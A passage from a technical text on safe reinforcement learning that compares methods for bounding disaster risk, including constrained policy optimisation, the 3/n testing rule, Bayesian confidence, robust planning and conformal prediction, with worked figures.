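The learner reduces cost in states where the adjusted estimate is at least p, and tries to increase the success probability in all other states. When reducing cost would lower that probability, the learner removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. It does not enforce the required probability during training. The convergence proof covers a locally optimal policy for the adjusted problem, not the original one.

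Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO with p = 0.5 on five simulated control tasks, two of which had random noise in the agent's actions. With equal amounts of training, RAPCPO reached the goal in 78.49% of runs on a navigation task, compared with 62.29% for RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for deterministic environments. On an aircraft task, the rates were 88.67% for RAPCPO and 73.98% for RC-PPO. When they replaced their equation for V with a simpler one that gives feedback only at the goal, the success rate on a noisy hopping task fell from 94% to 32%.

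These rates are far above 0.5, so p does not precisely control the success rate. On the hopping task, any p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 upwards raised the cost sharply for little gain. At p = 0 the agent hardly moved, since that minimised cost. A policy that just meets p = 0.5 may also have a disaster risk of 0.5.

| | Probabilistic shield | SC2 | RAPCPO |
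|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Safety dynamics | Safety dynamics | None beyond its own runs |
| Requirement holds during training | Yes, for each run | Yes, for each run | No |
| Test environments | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Requirement in the tests | Risk at most 0.001 to 0.05 | Nested, with outer probability 0.5 or 0.9 | Success probability at least 0.5 |

### Three divided by the number of trials

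The designer can test any policy, however it was produced, by running it many times. If the runs are independent and each has a probability r of disaster, the probability that n runs include no disaster is (1 − r)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n runs pass without a disaster, 3/n is an upper bound on the risk at 95% confidence. A policy with a higher risk would get through n runs without a disaster less than 5% of the time.

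The designer needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that a risk limit of 0.001 is met, and 3 billion for a limit of one in a billion. Aviation applies the one-in-a-billion limit to each flight hour, and 3 billion hours is 50 times the 60 million hours that the example fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew in its whole life. Huang and colleagues tested their planner with three vehicles in 1,000 trials without a collision, which shows only that the risk was at most 0.003, or 3,000 times their limit.

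A policy needs to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. With a limit of 0.001, a policy whose true risk is 0.0005 completes 3,000 runs without a disaster only 22% of the time, and one whose risk is 0.0001 does so 74% of the time. A single disaster in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test designed from the start to allow one disaster would need about 4,700 runs.

The bound also holds only if the test runs resemble future missions. Three thousand runs in dry weather give little evidence about driving in the rain, and runs in a simulator test the policy only on simulated terrain. If the designer changes the policy after a failed test, the count of runs has to restart from zero.

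### Probability of disaster and confidence in the estimate

A requirement that the risk be at most 0.001 does not specify how sure the designer must be that it is met. In their method, PSyCo, Belzner and Wirsing specify the required probability and the required confidence separately. The probability concerns chance in the environment and the confidence concerns the tester's ignorance, and more testing can reduce only the ignorance.

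They use Bayesian statistics, starting from the assumption that every value of the safety probability is equally plausible. After s safe runs and v unsafe ones, their belief about this probability follows a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. If all n runs were safe, the confidence that the risk is at most δ is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹.

For δ = 0.001, this reaches 95% after 2,994 clean runs, almost the same as under the 3/n rule. The same assumption gives a predicted risk of 1/(n + 2) for the next run.

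| Clean runs | Confidence that the risk is at most 0.01 | Confidence that the risk is at most 0.001 | Predicted risk of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.0010 |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.0003 |

After 1,000 clean runs, the predicted risk of the next run meets a limit of 0.001, but there is still a 37% chance that the true risk is above that limit. This matters little to someone who will use the rover once. It should matter more to a manufacturer about to build 10,000 rovers, because an excessive risk would affect all of them.

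PSyCo also uses the confidence to guide training, instead of gradually updating a penalty as the Lagrangian method does. While the confidence is below the required level, the learner only tries to reduce violations. Above that level, the weight on reward rises linearly with the confidence. If the required confidence is 0.98, for example, the weight is 0 at that level, 0.5 at 0.99 and 1 at complete certainty.

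In one experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without colliding with it too often. It had to stay within the permitted number of collisions in at least 85% of runs, with 98% confidence. After 60,000 training runs, the share of acceptable runs was just above 85%. A version that used the observed share instead of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and followed the particle less closely.

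During training, the learner keeps changing the policy and pools the results, so the confidence does not refer to any single policy. Belzner and Wirsing therefore also test the policy with its settings fixed. They update the confidence after each run and stop once they are 98% confident that the policy meets the requirement or that it does not, so 24 runs without a violation are enough to pass. Checking after every run makes the test more lenient than it looks. A policy that is acceptable in just under 85% of runs has a 2% chance of completing the first 24 without a violation, and it can still pass later if it does not, so its overall chance of passing is above 2%. Fixing the number of runs in advance would avoid this.

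### Small errors over long runs

Because direct testing needs so many runs, designers often calculate the risk from a model instead. But a model that is almost right at each step can be badly wrong about a whole mission. Suppose that, at every step, the model leaves out a hazard that has probability η. As with repeated missions, the risk it has missed over T steps is

1 − (1 − η)ᵀ,

which is close to Tη as long as that product is small.

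| Missed risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |

Over a mission of 1,000 steps, an error of one in a million per step is enough to use up a limit of 0.001. A shield's guarantee has the same weakness, because it holds only in the model used to compute the shield.

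Learning the model from data does not necessarily save testing. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a hazard of one in a million per step takes about 3 million clean steps. That is 3,000 missions of 1,000 steps, as many as a direct test needs. However, a model saves testing if it shows that a disaster requires several failures at once. If a disaster happens only when two independent parts both fail, and each fails with probability at most 0.03, the risk is at most 0.0009. About 100 clean trials of each part support this, instead of 3,000 trials of the whole system. The argument depends on the two failures being independent.

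#### Planning for the worst model in a range

Robust planning replaces each exact probability with a range and requires the policy to meet the limit for every model those ranges allow. Dimitrova and colleagues let the transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters within known bounds. They look for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those whose worst-case risk stays within the limit.

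Suppose the designer of the extended rover knows only that an attempt to break free ends in disaster with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. With a limit of 0.0145, the rover has to plan for 0.15. It still takes the Ridge, but when stranded it may try to free itself only one time in three. If the probability were known to be 0.10, it could try one time in two. The method of Dimitrova and colleagues, which adds up step risks along each path, would not permit any attempt.

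The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, which the designer has to supply. As in the procedure for δ = 0, the models must also include every transition that can happen. If nobody has thought of a landslide on the Road, none of the models includes one, and planning for the worst model does not protect against it.

Ranges estimated from data can miss the true values. A designer who uses 95% ranges for 100 separate probabilities should expect about five ranges to miss. To have 95% confidence in all 100 ranges together, the designer can use the sum bound and set each range at 99.95%, which makes the ranges wider and the policy more cautious.

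#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures how far a model's past predictions were from the truth and uses those errors to draw margins around new predictions. The model can be any predictor, including a neural network. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply it to agents whose environment is unknown and possibly random. They train a neural network to predict the next state. They then measure its errors on 1,000 separate runs and choose margins wide enough to contain the whole path in at least 90% of cases. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they check whether the predicted path, with its margins, stays clear of every unsafe state.

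If a fraction f of N starting states pass this check, their lower bound on the probability of staying safe is

(f − √(ln(2/c) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − c),

where α is the permitted share of paths that leave the margins and c is the chance of having drawn an unrepresentative set of starting states. With their values of α = 0.1, c = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the bound is at most 0.83, even if every starting state passes. The method therefore cannot certify a risk below 0.17 at these settings. If the 1,000 runs used to set the margins included no disaster, the 3/n rule alone would give a much lower bound, 0.003.

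Certifying a risk of 0.001 with this formula would take about 18 million starting states, mostly because the square-root term shrinks slowly as N grows. An exact calculation for the case where every starting state passes would need only about 17,000. The formula also multiplies confidence and probability into a single figure, which can be the same for a risky policy and a poorly tested one, whereas PSyCo keeps confidence and probability separate.

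The margins also show which starting states are safe, and Ma and colleagues train the policy to keep the margins clear of unsafe states for longer and longer. In a pole-balancing task, their policies had a high guaranteed probability of safety for 50 steps, while none of the five other learners they tested had a useful guarantee beyond 20. In the drone tasks, some other learners had guarantees that lasted as long, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

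The bound requires starting states drawn independently from the distribution that the agent will meet in use, and separate data for setting the margins. It covers only a fixed number of steps. Ma and colleagues also assume that the margins are reliable from every starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, so the paths that leave the margins could all begin from a few difficult starting states. With this weaker guarantee, the designer would have to subtract α from the share of safe starting states instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. This makes little difference when nearly all the starting states pass, but if only half do, it lowers the bound from about 0.40 to 0.35.
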